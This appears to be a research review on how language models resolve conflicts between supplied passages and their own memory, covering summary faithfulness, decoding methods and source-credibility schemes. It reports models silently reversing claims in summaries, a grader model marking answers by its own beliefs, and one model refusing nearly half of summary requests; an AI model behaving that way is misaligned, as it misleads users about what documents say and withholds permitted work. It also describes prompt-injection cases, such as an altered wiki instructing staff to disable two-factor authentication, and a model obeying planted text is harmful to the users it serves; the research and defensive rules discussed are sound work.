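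The models' task was to summarise the document. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unmodified, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The main measure is

FaithGap = faithful share of confirming summaries − faithful share of opposing summaries.

All the models had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap tended to grow with model size, from 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.1 for Llama 3.1 70B. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap under the plain prompt and summarised only 66.7% of the opposing documents faithfully. When Llama 3.1 70B was asked to reason step by step first, its gap widened to 40.7 points. The gap was close to zero on political, moral and other disputed subjects, where models have no confident belief.

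The researchers call these departures from the source silent, which describes some models better than others. Tulu 3 70B is an open model whose developers published its intermediate training stages. On documents about safety-related subjects, it reversed the claim without indicating the change in 6.2% of summaries after supervised fine-tuning and in 46.9% after preference training with DPO. Claude Sonnet refused to write a summary in 46.6% of cases and reversed the claim in only 1.3%. A refusal is unhelpful, but unlike a silent reversal, it doesn't mislead readers about what the document states.

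Zahraei and colleagues also asked seven models to summarize 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. Between 37.2% and 45.7% of the summaries were unfaithful under the plain prompt. Almost none reversed the claim. The usual fault was hedging, such as writing that a post "claims" something the post had presented as confirmed. It seems harsh to count this as a failure, since a careful journalist might use the same word.

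The cause of the gap matters for the choice of label. The researchers suggest that preference data meant to make models harmless often marks a faithful summary of a false or harmful document as the worse response, which would be applying a reject label to a document question. When they rebuilt the preference pairs to prefer the faithful summary and repeated only the DPO stage, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

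Safety data explains only part of the problem. Removing it from training made summaries on safety-related subjects 7.5 points more faithful after DPO, but the overall gap only fell from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Tulu 3's reward model, which scores responses during training, usually rated faithful summaries higher than unfaithful ones. It did so in 97.4% of pairs on disputed subjects but in 78.6% on safety-related subjects, where the models departed most from their sources.

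Telling models to be faithful helped most of them, with a median gain of 8.8 points, but made five of the fifteen less faithful. Without this instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported a false claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The instruction prohibited adding knowledge or opinion, and the model's faithfulness on documents about sensitive social subjects fell by 26.3 points. A developer who wants faithful summaries should probably let the model disagree openly.

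Models also make the reverse mistake and answer a factual question with whatever the supplied text states. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, gave models multiple-choice questions together with a paragraph arguing for a wrong option, then asked "What is the correct answer?" They counted only the questions each model had answered correctly without the paragraph, so p was 1 and following the paragraph was always an error.

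The experiment varied where the paragraph appeared. Chat software marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant (the model itself). Five of the six tuned models accepted more misinformation from user messages than from assistant messages. They also accepted more when the user sent the paragraph as a separate message than when it shared a message with the question. The difference was usually 5 to 8 percentage points, but averaged 22 for Mistral 7B.

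Han and colleagues then tested the pretrained versions of the four open models. All four were most susceptible to misinformation in assistant messages, but after instruction tuning, three were most susceptible to it in a separate user message. Tuning therefore changed where misinformation influenced the models most, although this doesn't by itself show that it made them more susceptible overall. The effect weakened as the false text grew longer. Adding a warning about misinformation to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, helped the two OpenAI models but made no significant difference to the open ones.

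A paragraph's position doesn't change whether it is true, so position shouldn't affect the answer to a factual question. But it is a reasonable clue to what the user wants, since people who supply a document often have questions about it. The tuned models seem to have learned something like this and then applied it to a question that asked for the correct answer. Developers of retrieval systems have to choose where to insert passages, and these results suggest that the choice can affect how readily a model treats them as true.

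### True updates can look like falsehoods

Suppose a model learned in training that one person heads a company, and then reads an article that names another. The company may have appointed a new head, or someone may have altered the article. An entity-substitution program could have produced the same sentence as an honest journalist, so the model can't tell from the sentence alone which happened. When updates and falsehoods look the same, training can only make the model follow both more often or both less often.

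Other information can separate the two cases. A passage dated after the model's training data ended is more likely to be an update, especially if the question is about something that changes. Independent reports of the same change also help. But entity substitution usually replaces only the answer and leaves the passage's date and apparent publisher unchanged, so training on such passages does little to teach a model to use these clues. The question sets also contain few true updates. Natural Questions, for example, dates from 2019, so its golden passages are older than Llama 2 and the other models that researchers now train on it.

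Reject labels could therefore harm a system that has to handle new facts. If the older answer is the target in every training conflict, a model may learn to treat any departure from memory as an error. Hong, Fang, Tu and their colleagues don't test their models on facts that changed after training, so their results can't confirm or rule this out.

The indirect evidence makes the harm plausible. As described earlier, models trained only to resist misleading hints or users' wrong suggestions also rejected many correct ones. But none of those experiments used an answer that was true when the model was trained and later became false, which is when a confident memory is most misleading.

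The opposing documents in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* are written as reports on large studies whose conclusions contradict what the model learned. A real medical reversal might well reach a model in the same form, so a model that reverses such conclusions in its summaries could conceal a true discovery as easily as a false one. However, the factual claims tested in the paper were false or harmful by design, so it doesn't show how the models would treat a true reversal.

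Researchers could directly test how many true updates a model stops accepting for each falsehood it learns to resist. They could collect questions whose answers changed after the model's training data ended, and pair each with a current passage and a copy altered to give a third, false answer. They would then compare the model's responses before and after training on reject labels. The true updates would need to come from several kinds of source, since a model could otherwise pass by learning to trust the style of one news agency.

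### Believing a passage and obeying it

AI companies publish rules on whether their models should believe claims in supplied text and whether they should obey instructions in it. These two issues are easy to confuse. The Russia passage makes a claim about a meeting. If someone added a sentence telling AI models to forward the user's emails to a stranger, a model could ignore that instruction and still believe the claim.

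OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, though OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully do so. The rules below come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company has since revised the document, and an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

By default, OpenAI gives no authority to quoted text, file attachments or tool outputs, including search results, so the model must treat any instructions in them as information. Developers and users can't remove this rule, but they can delegate authority to a document. For example, a user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature implicitly wants it to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI considers a file in the project's directory more trustworthy than one in a downloads folder, and tells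 the model not to trust instructions on a random web page at all.

A source with no authority over a model can still have an r above 0. A weather service can't give a model orders, but its temperature readings may be excellent evidence. For factual claims, OpenAI wants its models to get facts right, rely on evidence from reliable sources, and look things up or hedge when they aren't confident. In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved response searches the web, while the rejected one gives a census figure from memory that is probably out of date. This agrees with the rule r > p, because memory is unreliable for a number that keeps changing.

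OpenAI treats document questions differently. It says that a model asked to translate or reformat a text should leave everything else as it is. In one example, a developer asks for type annotations on code that contains a bug. The model should keep the bug, and should point it out if a person asked in a chat but add no comment if another program will read the output. By the same reasoning, a French translation of the Russia passage should place the meeting in "Russie", and in a chat the model could add that the ministers met in Hungary. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* would also count this response as faithful. The demand for accuracy also doesn't apply where a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth, as in fiction or counterfactual reasoning.

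Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), sets out the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, and describes itself as playing a crucial role in training. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants its models to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as orders. It leaves Claude to judge how reliable such material is, for example by trusting a well-established programming tool more than a low-quality website.

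Both companies expect the model to work out what the user wants and how good the source is, which is harder to train than a fixed follow or reject label. The training recipes described so far also don't teach the difference between believing a passage and obeying it, since their altered passages contain false answers but no embedded commands. That difference matters in practice because the models that Kanaan and colleagues tested often acted on notices they had just rated as untrustworthy.

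Some sentences are both claims and instructions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model to apply new security procedures from the company's internal wiki. The user has delegated authority to the page, and a company wiki is normally a reliable guide to company policy. But an attacker has altered the page to include instructions for staff to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. In the approved response, the model reports these steps, explains why they look suspicious and asks the user to confirm them before changing anything. If the user had only asked what the page contained, the model could have reported the same steps without needing permission, ideally with the same warning.

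## Can the user's instruction decide between passage and memory?

Follow and reject labels don't contradict each other if something in the input predicts which one applies, and the user's instruction is the obvious candidate. The historian cataloguing forged documents could write "use only the passage", and the student could write "ignore the passage", so "Russia" and "Hungary" would be targets for different inputs. This works only if the model obeys the instruction and the user knows which source to ask for.

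### Training on both instructions

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, built a training set in which each question appears twice with the same counterfactual passage. The target is the context answer when the instruction is to consider only the context, and the original answer when the instruction is to ignore it. The two copies are otherwise identical, so only the instruction indicates which answer the model should give.

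A language model wrote the false passages, which cover 23 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or the maker of a product. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples and measured pair accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly under both instructions. A model that always follows the passage gets 0%, and one that picks a source at random each time gets at most 25%. The fine-tuned model scored about 90% on new questions of the same kind. Without fine-tuning, the model scored about 88% when given ten worked examples in the prompt. Across Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the fine-tuned models scored between 85% and 95%.

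The skill transferred only partly to other kinds of question. One test added a reasoning step. For example, the passage puts London in France and Tunis in the same country as London, and the question asks which country Tunis is in. The fine-tuned model lost a little accuracy on these questions, and the model given worked examples lost much more. Another test used arithmetic. A model told that 5 = 9 and asked for (5 + 1)/2 should answer 5 if it accepts the premise and 3 if it ignores it. Both versions did much worse on this test. In general, the models followed a passage better when they could copy the answer from it than when the passage changed only one step of a calculation.

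Minder and colleagues also replaced the written instruction with a number, "Context weight: 0" or "Context weight: 1". Models trained on the numbers followed written instructions well, but models trained on written instructions did poorly with the numbers, probably because Llama could already interpret the sentences before this training but had to learn what a context weight meant.

### A switch inside the model

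The same researchers then looked for the part of the model that determines whether it answers from the passage or from memory. They ran a question and passage under both instructions and copied internal activations from one run into the other. Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the end of the prompt was enough to switch the answer, but the passage's answer didn't become probable until after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to select the source, and the later layers to retrieve the answer.

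They found that a single direction in the model's internal state at layer 16 carries most of this choice. Let h be the state, a long list of numbers, and u a vector of length 1 that points in this direction. The intervention replaces h with

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu.

It replaces h's component along u with a chosen value c and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The researchers set c to 6 for the passage and −6 for memory. With no instruction in the prompt, this gave the fine-tuned model a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for written instructions.

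The same direction worked in the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had never been trained on this task. Its pair accuracy reached 73%, well above its accuracy with written instructions. The model could evidently already switch between sources but had trouble doing so in response to an instruction. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma and Mistral. However, only people who can change a model's internal state can use this method, which excludes users of a commercial chatbot.

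Training separate models for the two behaviours also gives an adjustable setting. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) fine-tunes two small models, each about a tenth the size of the main one. One learns to follow the passage and the other to rely on its memory. The system takes the difference between their word predictions, multiplies it by a factor α and applies the result to the main model's predictions. No single model is trained on both of the conflicting targets, and α can also take intermediate values.

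### Keeping the dataset from giving the label away

Adding instructions to existing training examples would take less work but might not teach a model to follow them. Suppose a developer added "use only the passage" to the KAFT examples and "ignore the passage" to the RbFT examples. The labels would no longer contradict each other, but the model could still tell the two sets apart by RbFT's five-passage format, and the training loss would not favor using the instruction over using the format.

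Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, show how badly this can go in a related task. Their experiments concern sufficient and insufficient contexts rather than instructions. A model should answer when the context contains the necessary information and reply "I don't know" when it doesn't. They used reinforcement learning to train models on multi-hop questions, which need facts from several passages, and single-hop questions, which need only one. In some runs, all the sufficient contexts came from one kind of question and all the insufficient contexts from the other. In the paired runs, every question appeared with both a sufficient and an insufficient context.

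The table gives the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training data | Multi-hop: abstains although the answer is there | Multi-hop: answers although it is missing | Single-hop: abstains although the answer is there | Single-hop: answers although it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 56.6% | 6.0% | 45.4% |
| Multi-hop sufficient, single-hop insufficient | 2.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% | 1.4% |
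| Single-hop sufficient, multi-hop insufficient | 95.6% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 83.2% |
| Both contexts for every question | 10.6% | 18.1% | 7.7% | 13.7% |

In the third row, the model learned to abstain on multi-hop questions and answer single-hop ones, almost regardless of the context. It learned the opposite habit when the sources were swapped. Qwen3 4B was less susceptible, with no error rate above 36% after mismatched training, so the shortcut isn't inevitable. A developer can avoid the risk with little extra work by making both versions of each example from the same question.

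Zhang and colleagues got the best results by training on roughly equal numbers of sufficient and insufficient contexts. When they trained two Llama models on sufficient contexts alone, both models answered every question whose answer was missing from the context.

Nobody has shown that mismatched data has the same effect on follow and reject instructions, but the same reasoning applies. Minder and colleagues rule out the shortcut of choosing a source by recognising the dataset, because their pairs keep the dataset, question and passage the same under both instructions. Pair accuracy would also reveal the shortcut, since a model relying on it would use the same source both times and get one half of every pair wrong.

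### Instructions alone

Special training would be unnecessary if ordinary models already obeyed such instructions. *Task Matters* tested this with four-option multiple-choice questions on models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. When GPT-5.2 was supposed to rely only on its own knowledge, it gave its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage supported that answer. This fell to 33.7% with a plausible contradicting passage and 71.8% with an implausible one. More strongly worded instructions changed the scores but not the pattern.

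The plausible passages came from questions with more than one defensible answer, so GPT-5.2 may have had good reason to change its answer, but it still used a source it was supposed to ignore. The opposite instruction, to use only the passage, didn't work reliably either. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower under it when the passage was implausible and contradicted its beliefs than when the passage matched them.

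Models that grade other models' answers can make the same mistake. In one example from *Task Matters*, a passage claimed that people can easily treat toothache at home and recommended remedies that included motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the reference answer was "Yes". A model repeated the passage's claim and its remedies. GPT-4o was supposed only to compare the response with the reference answer, but it marked the response as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. A developer who uses a model to check whether answers follow the passage may therefore get scores that partly reflect the grader's beliefs.

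A milder instruction asks the model to be sceptical of the passage rather than ignore it. In the truth mode of *When Context Misleads*, the prompt warns that the context may be misleading and asks for the factually correct answer. Without a passage, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 91.5% of questions from NQ-Swap, the set with replaced entities. With the altered passage and the warning, it correctly answered only 42.0%.

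The warning did have some effect on CounterFact, another set of false claims. The same model gave the passage's answer every time when told to follow the passage, but gave the true answer 36.0% of the time when told to be sceptical. It had the true answer in memory for 92.8% of these questions, so it still missed most of the corrections it could have made.

### Intent-Guided Decoding

*When Context Misleads* proposes enforcing the user's instruction while the model writes, without any training. Its method, Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD), runs the same model on three kinds of input, called branches. The user branch gets the original prompt, with the instruction, question and retrieved passages. The context branch gets the most relevant snippet of the retrieved text and an order to follow it. The memory branch gets no passage, and its predictions are averaged over three differently worded closed-book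 prompts.

Before writing the final answer, IGD gets a short preview from the context branch and one from the memory branch. For the Warsaw Pact question, these might be "Russia" and "Hungary". Let ℓ(y) be a branch's average log probability per token (a word or part of a word) for the answer y. IGD outputs "Hungary" immediately if

ℓ_memory(Hungary) − ℓ_memory(Russia) ≥ log 3,

ℓ_user(Hungary) − ℓ_user(Russia) ≥ 0,

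and the three closed-book prompts agree closely enough on the answer. In other words, memory has to favour its own answer by a factor of at least three per token, and the full prompt must not favour the passage's answer. The user's instruction enters through this last condition. If the prompt demands strict use of the passage, the user branch will normally prefer "Russia", and the filter won't apply.

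In all other cases, IGD adjusts the user branch's probability for each possible next token v:

p_final(v) ∝ p_user(v) × [p_context(v) / p_memory(v)]^λ.

A positive λ pushes the answer towards the passage and a negative one towards memory. Context-aware decoding, described earlier, uses a similar comparison but only pushes towards the passage.

Three things determine λ. A gate a, between 0 and 1, stays closed while the context and memory branches make similar predictions, so that IGD intervenes only in a conflict. The direction depends on a prior d, set to 0.9 in strict mode and 0.3 in truth mode, and on how confident each branch is:

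π = σ(log[d / (1 − d)] + log r_context − log r_memory),

λ = λ_max × a × (2π − 1).

Here σ is the logistic function, and r is higher when a branch concentrates its probability on a few tokens. Finally, IGD shrinks λ if the favoured source looks weak, for instance if the snippet doesn't support the previewed answer or the closed-book answers disagree.

When the two branches are equally confident, π equals d, so 2π − 1 is 0.8 in strict mode and −0.4 in truth mode. A large enough difference in confidence can overrule the prior. In truth mode, IGD favours the passage only if the context branch is more than 2.3 times as confident as memory. In strict mode, it favours memory only if memory is more than nine times as confident as the context branch.

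Suppose the user branch gives "Russia" 60% and "Hungary" 40%, the context branch gives "Russia" 90%, and the memory branch gives "Hungary" 90%. With the gate fully open, λ_max set to 1 and nothing shrinking λ, truth mode lowers the probability of "Russia" from 60% to about 21%, while strict mode raises it to 98%.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first three rows use misleading passages, and the other rows use passages that support the correct answer. In the first three rows, the truth-mode and no-passage columns count true answers, while the strict-mode columns count answers that agree with the passage.

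| Questions | No passage | Truth mode, prompt only | Truth mode, IGD | Strict mode, prompt only | Strict mode, IGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 91.5 | 42.0 | 77.0 | 63.0 | 81.0 |
| CounterFact | 92.8 | 36.0 | 89.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ConflictBank | 61.2 | 12.0 | 55.4 | 84.4 | 89.2 |
| SQuAD | 31.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| TriviaQA | 65.6 | 90.2 | 85.6 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| Natural Questions | 37.2 | 74.2 | 70.8 | 74.6 | 76.4 |

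IGD makes models follow both instructions better. In truth mode, it recovers most of the knowledge that misleading passages had suppressed, but loses 3 to 6 points when the passages are correct. In strict mode, there is almost no loss, because the passage's answer is the right one in every row. On all five models tested, IGD also had the best truth-mode average among the methods that used the passages, including methods that have the model reason about its own confidence.

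The gains depend on what the model has memorized. Mistral 7B answered 68.5% of the NQ-Swap questions correctly without a passage, and IGD raised its truth-mode score only from 17.5% to 43.0%. The memory branch also has to be stable. Replacing Qwen's three closed-book prompts with one lowered its average on the misleading sets from 73.7% to 54.5%. IGD is therefore fairly compute-intensive, since each token requires predictions from five prompts instead of one.

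The prior also contributes. Removing it lowered Qwen's truth-mode average on misleading passages to 63.1% and its strict-mode agreement with them from 90.1% to 83.4%. The prompt still contained the written instruction in both cases, which is further evidence that the model on its own doesn't give the instruction enough weight.

### Wanting the truth doesn't identify the better source

A strict instruction to answer from the passage settles a question about what the document says. An instruction to give the true answer makes the user's goal clear, but doesn't identify whether the passage or the model's memory is correct. For example, one model may correctly remember that the ministers met in Hungary but read a passage that says Russia, while another wrongly remembers Poland but reads the golden passage, which correctly says Hungary.

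| Passage | Memory | "Use only the passage" | "Use only your memory" | "Give the true answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Hungary | Russia | Hungary | Hungary |
| Hungary | Poland | Hungary | Poland | Hungary |

In both rows, the passage contradicts the model's memory. To give the true answer, the model has to rely on its memory in the top row and on the passage in the bottom row. An instruction to ignore the context, like the one in Minder and colleagues' training set, would make the model in the bottom row give the false answer "Poland".

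IGD's truth mode fills this gap with its prior of 0.3, which is an assumption about source reliability. That prior suits a test in which half of the question sets contain misleading passages. A student with a good encyclopedia also wants the truth, but should start by trusting the passage. The researchers found that lowering the truth-mode prior improves accuracy on misleading passages but makes the model more likely to depart from correct ones.

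With Qwen2.5-14B, IGD's truth mode scored about 44 points higher on average than the sceptical prompt alone when passages were misleading, and about 5 points lower when they were correct. By this rough estimate, it improves overall accuracy if more than about 10% of passages are misleading. If only 1% were misleading, it would lower accuracy by about 4 points. The threshold would be different in a deployed system because these questions were chosen for testing, but a developer can't assume that a user who asks for the truth is better off with a sceptical model.

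### When the user states no preference

Most people don't tell a search tool whether to trust its own results, so the system has to infer what they want or use a default. Sometimes the question is enough to go on. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) treats phrases such as "Based on this document" and "Based on your own knowledge" as signals of which source the model should follow. Minder and colleagues give an example without such a phrase, in which a user shows a model a newspaper opinion article. If the user asks for its main argument, the model should keep to the article. If the user then asks for criticisms of the argument, the model should draw on its own knowledge, even if the article presents its conclusion as established fact.

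Many questions contain no such clue. "In which country did Warsaw Pact officials meet to dissolve the alliance?" could come from the historian or the student. Minder and colleagues and *When Context Misleads* don't solve this problem, because the instruction is always explicit in their tests. The internal direction in Llama shows that a model can select a source without an instruction, but the researchers chose its value in those experiments and left it to future work to have the model decide when to use the context.

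The default matters less in some cases than in others. Let d now be the probability that an ambiguous question is a document question. When the passage and memory conflict, let c be the probability that the passage is factually right and m the probability that memory is. Following the passage always satisfies a user with a document question, and satisfies a user with a factual question if the passage is right. It is the better default when

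d + (1 − d)c > (1 − d)m,

which simplifies to

d > (m − c) / (1 + m − c).

If the source is more reliable than memory, c is greater than m, and following the passage is the better default whatever the user meant. The model needs to infer intent only when its memory is more reliable. In the earlier example, the source is right 60% of the time and memory is right 90% of the time. When they conflict, the passage is right 13% of the time and memory 78%, so following the passage is better if at least 40% of such questions are about the document. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they often aren't.

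A fixed default is bound to suit some products better than others. In May 2024, as *Don't Pick a Winner* recounts, a search engine's AI answers recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, because the system had faithfully repeated a joke from a forum. A tool for studying internet humour could have given the same answer correctly. *Don't Pick a Winner* makes the point mathematically for factual questions. If a share π of contexts is right, the expected score of any fixed rule is

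S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0),

where S(1) is what the rule scores if every context is right and S(0) what it scores if none is. A graph of S against π is therefore a straight line. A system that knows π can switch rules as π changes, so it does at least as well as any single line everywhere.

Its proposed system lets the user set π. A small classifier estimates the probability P that a candidate answer is right, after training on data in which a quarter of the contexts were right. For an answer taken from the context, the system then computes

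logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit 0.25,

where logit x = log[x / (1 − x)]. Suppose the classifier gives "Russia" a probability of 30%. If the user sets π to 0.9, this rises to about 92%, and if the user sets it to 0.1, it falls to about 13%. The system outputs its most probable candidate if the adjusted probability is above one half, and otherwise abstains.

The system's score was the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The researchers set π to the true share of right contexts. When half the contexts were right, the system beat the best fixed method by 21 points with Qwen3.5 and 4 points with Llama 3.1. The advantage disappeared as the share of right contexts approached 100%, where following the passage is already the best rule. The method also depends on the classifier's estimates, which were poor on a new type of passage, where it gave an average probability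 of 49% to answers that were right only 18% of the time.

Few users could choose a sensible value of π for a collection they have never examined. The developer can estimate it by checking a sample of passages, but the user knows better than the developer whether a question is about what a document says. So it would make sense for the developer to set the starting level of trust in the passages, and for the user's request to determine whether the model reports what the passage says or tries to give the true answer.

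OpenAI's rules allow roughly this arrangement. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the rules, lists the order of authority as platform, developer, user and guideline, and says explicit instructions override implicit ones at the same level. A developer could therefore make "answer from the uploaded contract" the default for a legal tool, and let users ask separately whether the contract's claims are true.

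Retrieved text has no authority under these rules, so a passage can't set the default. Otherwise, an attacker could add "Answer only from this document" to a false web page and switch the model into strict mode. Training on paired instructions could be vulnerable to this. Minder and colleagues put the instruction directly after the passage in the same prompt, and they don't test passages that contain instructions. A developer who uses their method should include such passages in the training data and train the model to obey only the instruction from the user or developer.

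## Can the reliability of the source decide?

When a student asks for the true answer, the model still has to choose between the passage and its memory. Knowing who published the passage could help, since the claim that the Warsaw Pact's ministers met in Russia deserves more trust in an official archive than in an anonymous forum post. Li and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022 as an extension of KAFT, which trains models to follow any relevant passage. They suggested a longer order of priority as future work:

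source 1 > source 2 > the model's memory > source 3 > irrelevant text.

A model trained this way would answer "Russia" if the passage came from source 1 and "Hungary" if it came from source 3. The two targets wouldn't contradict each other, because the inputs would name different sources. The order also agrees with the rule r > p if sources 1 and 2 are more reliable than memory and source 3 is less reliable.

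But memory doesn't have a fixed place in this order, because its reliability varies from fact to fact. A strict order also can't add up evidence. Suppose a newspaper that is right 90% of the time reports Russia, while two blogs that are each right 80% of the time report Hungary. If these are the only possible answers and the three sources err independently, the odds for Hungary are

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1) : (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 16 : 9.

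Hungary is the better answer, although a strict order would choose the newspaper's.

### Marking documents by credibility

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models to use credibility marks of high, medium or low, placed in front of each document. They call this method Credibility-aware Generation (CAG). Unlike the discriminators that look for altered text, the marks can flag honest mistakes as well as deliberate edits.

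For the training data, a search model scored how well each document or sentence matched the question, and the scores were divided into three levels. GPT-3.5 then wrote an explanation of the right answer that took account of the documents and their levels. It was given the right answer, so it didn't have to work out which document to believe. The training set contained about 15,000 examples with these explanations as targets.

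The training marks therefore measured relevance. Source reliability entered only in the tests, through a formula that combines three things. Let R be the document's relevance level, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), T its age when the user asks the question, and S the reliability level of its source. Then

A = max(R − floor(T / threshold), 1),

mark = min(A, S).

The threshold is how long news on the subject stays current, which a language model estimates at between one week and six months. If it is 30 days, a highly relevant article that is 70 days old drops two levels, from high to low. Because a document's mark is the minimum of its ratings, one bad rating is enough to make the mark low. A "low" mark can therefore mean off-topic, outdated or untrustworthy, and the model can't use the mark to distinguish between them.

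For the misinformation test, Pan and colleagues collected 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes, with one genuine article for each. They used language models to write fake articles supporting a wrong option. The table shows the share of questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly. Random guessing among the four options would score about 0.25.

| Share of fake articles | No marks | Marks, no training | Marks and CAG training |
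|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.392 | 0.515 | 0.679 |
| 67% | 0.283 | 0.402 | 0.640 |
| 75% | 0.204 | 0.315 | 0.613 |

Training helped most when fakes were most common. However, Pan and colleagues knew which articles were fake because they had commissioned them, and they rated the source of every fake as unreliable. The test measures how well a model uses correct ratings, but not whether anyone could have produced those ratings for real articles.

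Some of the gain may also come from practice at answering questions. When 75% of the articles were fake, Llama 2 7B scored 0.179 without marks and 0.442 with marks and CAG training. A version trained on the same data without marks or explanations scored 0.383 when it was given marks in the test, and the paper's appendix reports a slightly higher score.

The appendix also tests how much inaccurate marks matter, but only for relevance. On three sets of ordinary questions, Pan and colleagues replaced the search model's marks with perfect ones, which rated the supporting evidence high and everything else low. The average score of the CAG-trained Llama 7B rose by 14.4 points, and its score on the multi-step questions of MuSiQue rose from 0.340 to 0.626, so errors in the marks clearly lower scores. Giving a false article a high mark is probably the most harmful error, but neither this test nor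 the fake-news test included it.

A simpler method is to discard every document with a low mark. Pan and colleagues argue against this because imprecise marks would cause useful documents to be discarded too. In their tests on questions where some articles were outdated, Mistral without CAG training scored 0.679 with marks and 0.800 with the low-marked documents removed, not far below the 0.835 it reached with CAG training. But discarding barely helped on the fake-news questions, where the model scored 0.223.

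That last result is odd, because discarding low-rated articles removes every fake. The formula may explain this. Language models wrote the fakes to fit the question, so the search model could have scored the genuine article as less relevant and given it a low mark too. The model answering the question would then have had no articles left and would have been forced to guess.

### How models treat named sources by default

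Models already prefer some sources to others without such training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, organisation or other entity. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the models couldn't use memory to choose between them because the entity was invented. The sources were also invented, so opinions about real newspapers couldn't affect the results.

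The researchers measured how much the source names changed the model's answer:

preference = P(answer A with sources named) − P(answer A without sources).

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources and 80% when a government office supports it, the preference is 30 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues presented the tables in both orders because many models favour one position in the order.

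All 13 models preferred a table with any named source to one labelled "No source available". When both tables had sources, the overall ranking was government first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven models ranked both governments and newspapers above both types of individual. Models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The strength of these preferences varied. Gemma 3 4B favoured a government source by 29.6 points over no source, but by only 3.4 points over a social media user.

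Repetition easily overrode this ranking. The researchers compared the models' preferences when one government table was set against one social media table and when it was set against two identical ones.

| What supports the social media answer | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two tables from different users | 33.9 points |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points |

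The models responded to a second copy from the same user almost as strongly as to a second independent witness, although only the witness adds any evidence. When both users' names appeared above a single table, the models still preferred the government. In a RAG system, a false claim could therefore gain influence because the search component returned several copies of it.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer probabilities when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it was not. A second term in the loss kept its other answers close to the original model's. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a table from a government source conflicted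 with an unattributed one, while keeping 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. The method worked for government and social media sources even though the training examples contained only newspapers and private individuals.

The training also made the model respond more similarly to two tables from different users and to one table naming both users. That is desirable when the second table is a copy, but separate reports can corroborate each other, and a model that has learned to discount repeated text might discount them too.

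Models' answers about credibility don't always match these preferences. When the researchers asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers usually agreed with the models' behaviour, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they significantly favoured the opposite source. A developer who asks a model to rate publishers can't assume it will apply the same ratings when it reads their articles.

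### Ratings based on another model's memory

*Whose Facts Win?* excluded the model's memory from its test, but some systems use a model's memory to rate reliability. In *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model rates individual facts instead of whole documents. This suits questions that need several steps, because one false fact can make the answer wrong and a document can mix true and false statements.

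The system first splits each document into triples, such as (Donald Duck, creation year, 1934). A second model, the evaluator, checks whether the entities exist and whether the stated relation holds, then gives the triple a credibility score from 0 to 10. Its prompt asks it to rely on its "internal knowledge, reasoning, and inference". ReliableRAG ranks the triples by

reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility,

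with α = 0.4 in the experiments. Another model builds chains from the best triples, choosing at each step whether to add one or stop because the chain can answer the question. The final answer comes either from these triples or from the documents that contained them.

Jiang and colleagues added one false document per question and compared ideal ratings, which gave Wikipedia documents a 10 and the false one a 1, with realistic ratings from the evaluator. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions.

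| Method | Ideal ratings | Evaluator's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Document ratings in the prompt | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| Low-rated documents discarded | – | 38.6 |
| ReliableRAG, answering from triples | 53.4 | 40.3 |
| ReliableRAG, answering from whole documents | 55.1 | 32.3 |

Ordinary RAG scored 19.3 with the false document and 49.9 without it, so even the evaluator's ratings gave useful protection. But ReliableRAG beat simple discarding by less than two points on this question set, and by more on the other two. The version that returns whole documents lost the most from imperfect ratings, probably because one wrongly trusted triple can bring back all the false text around it.

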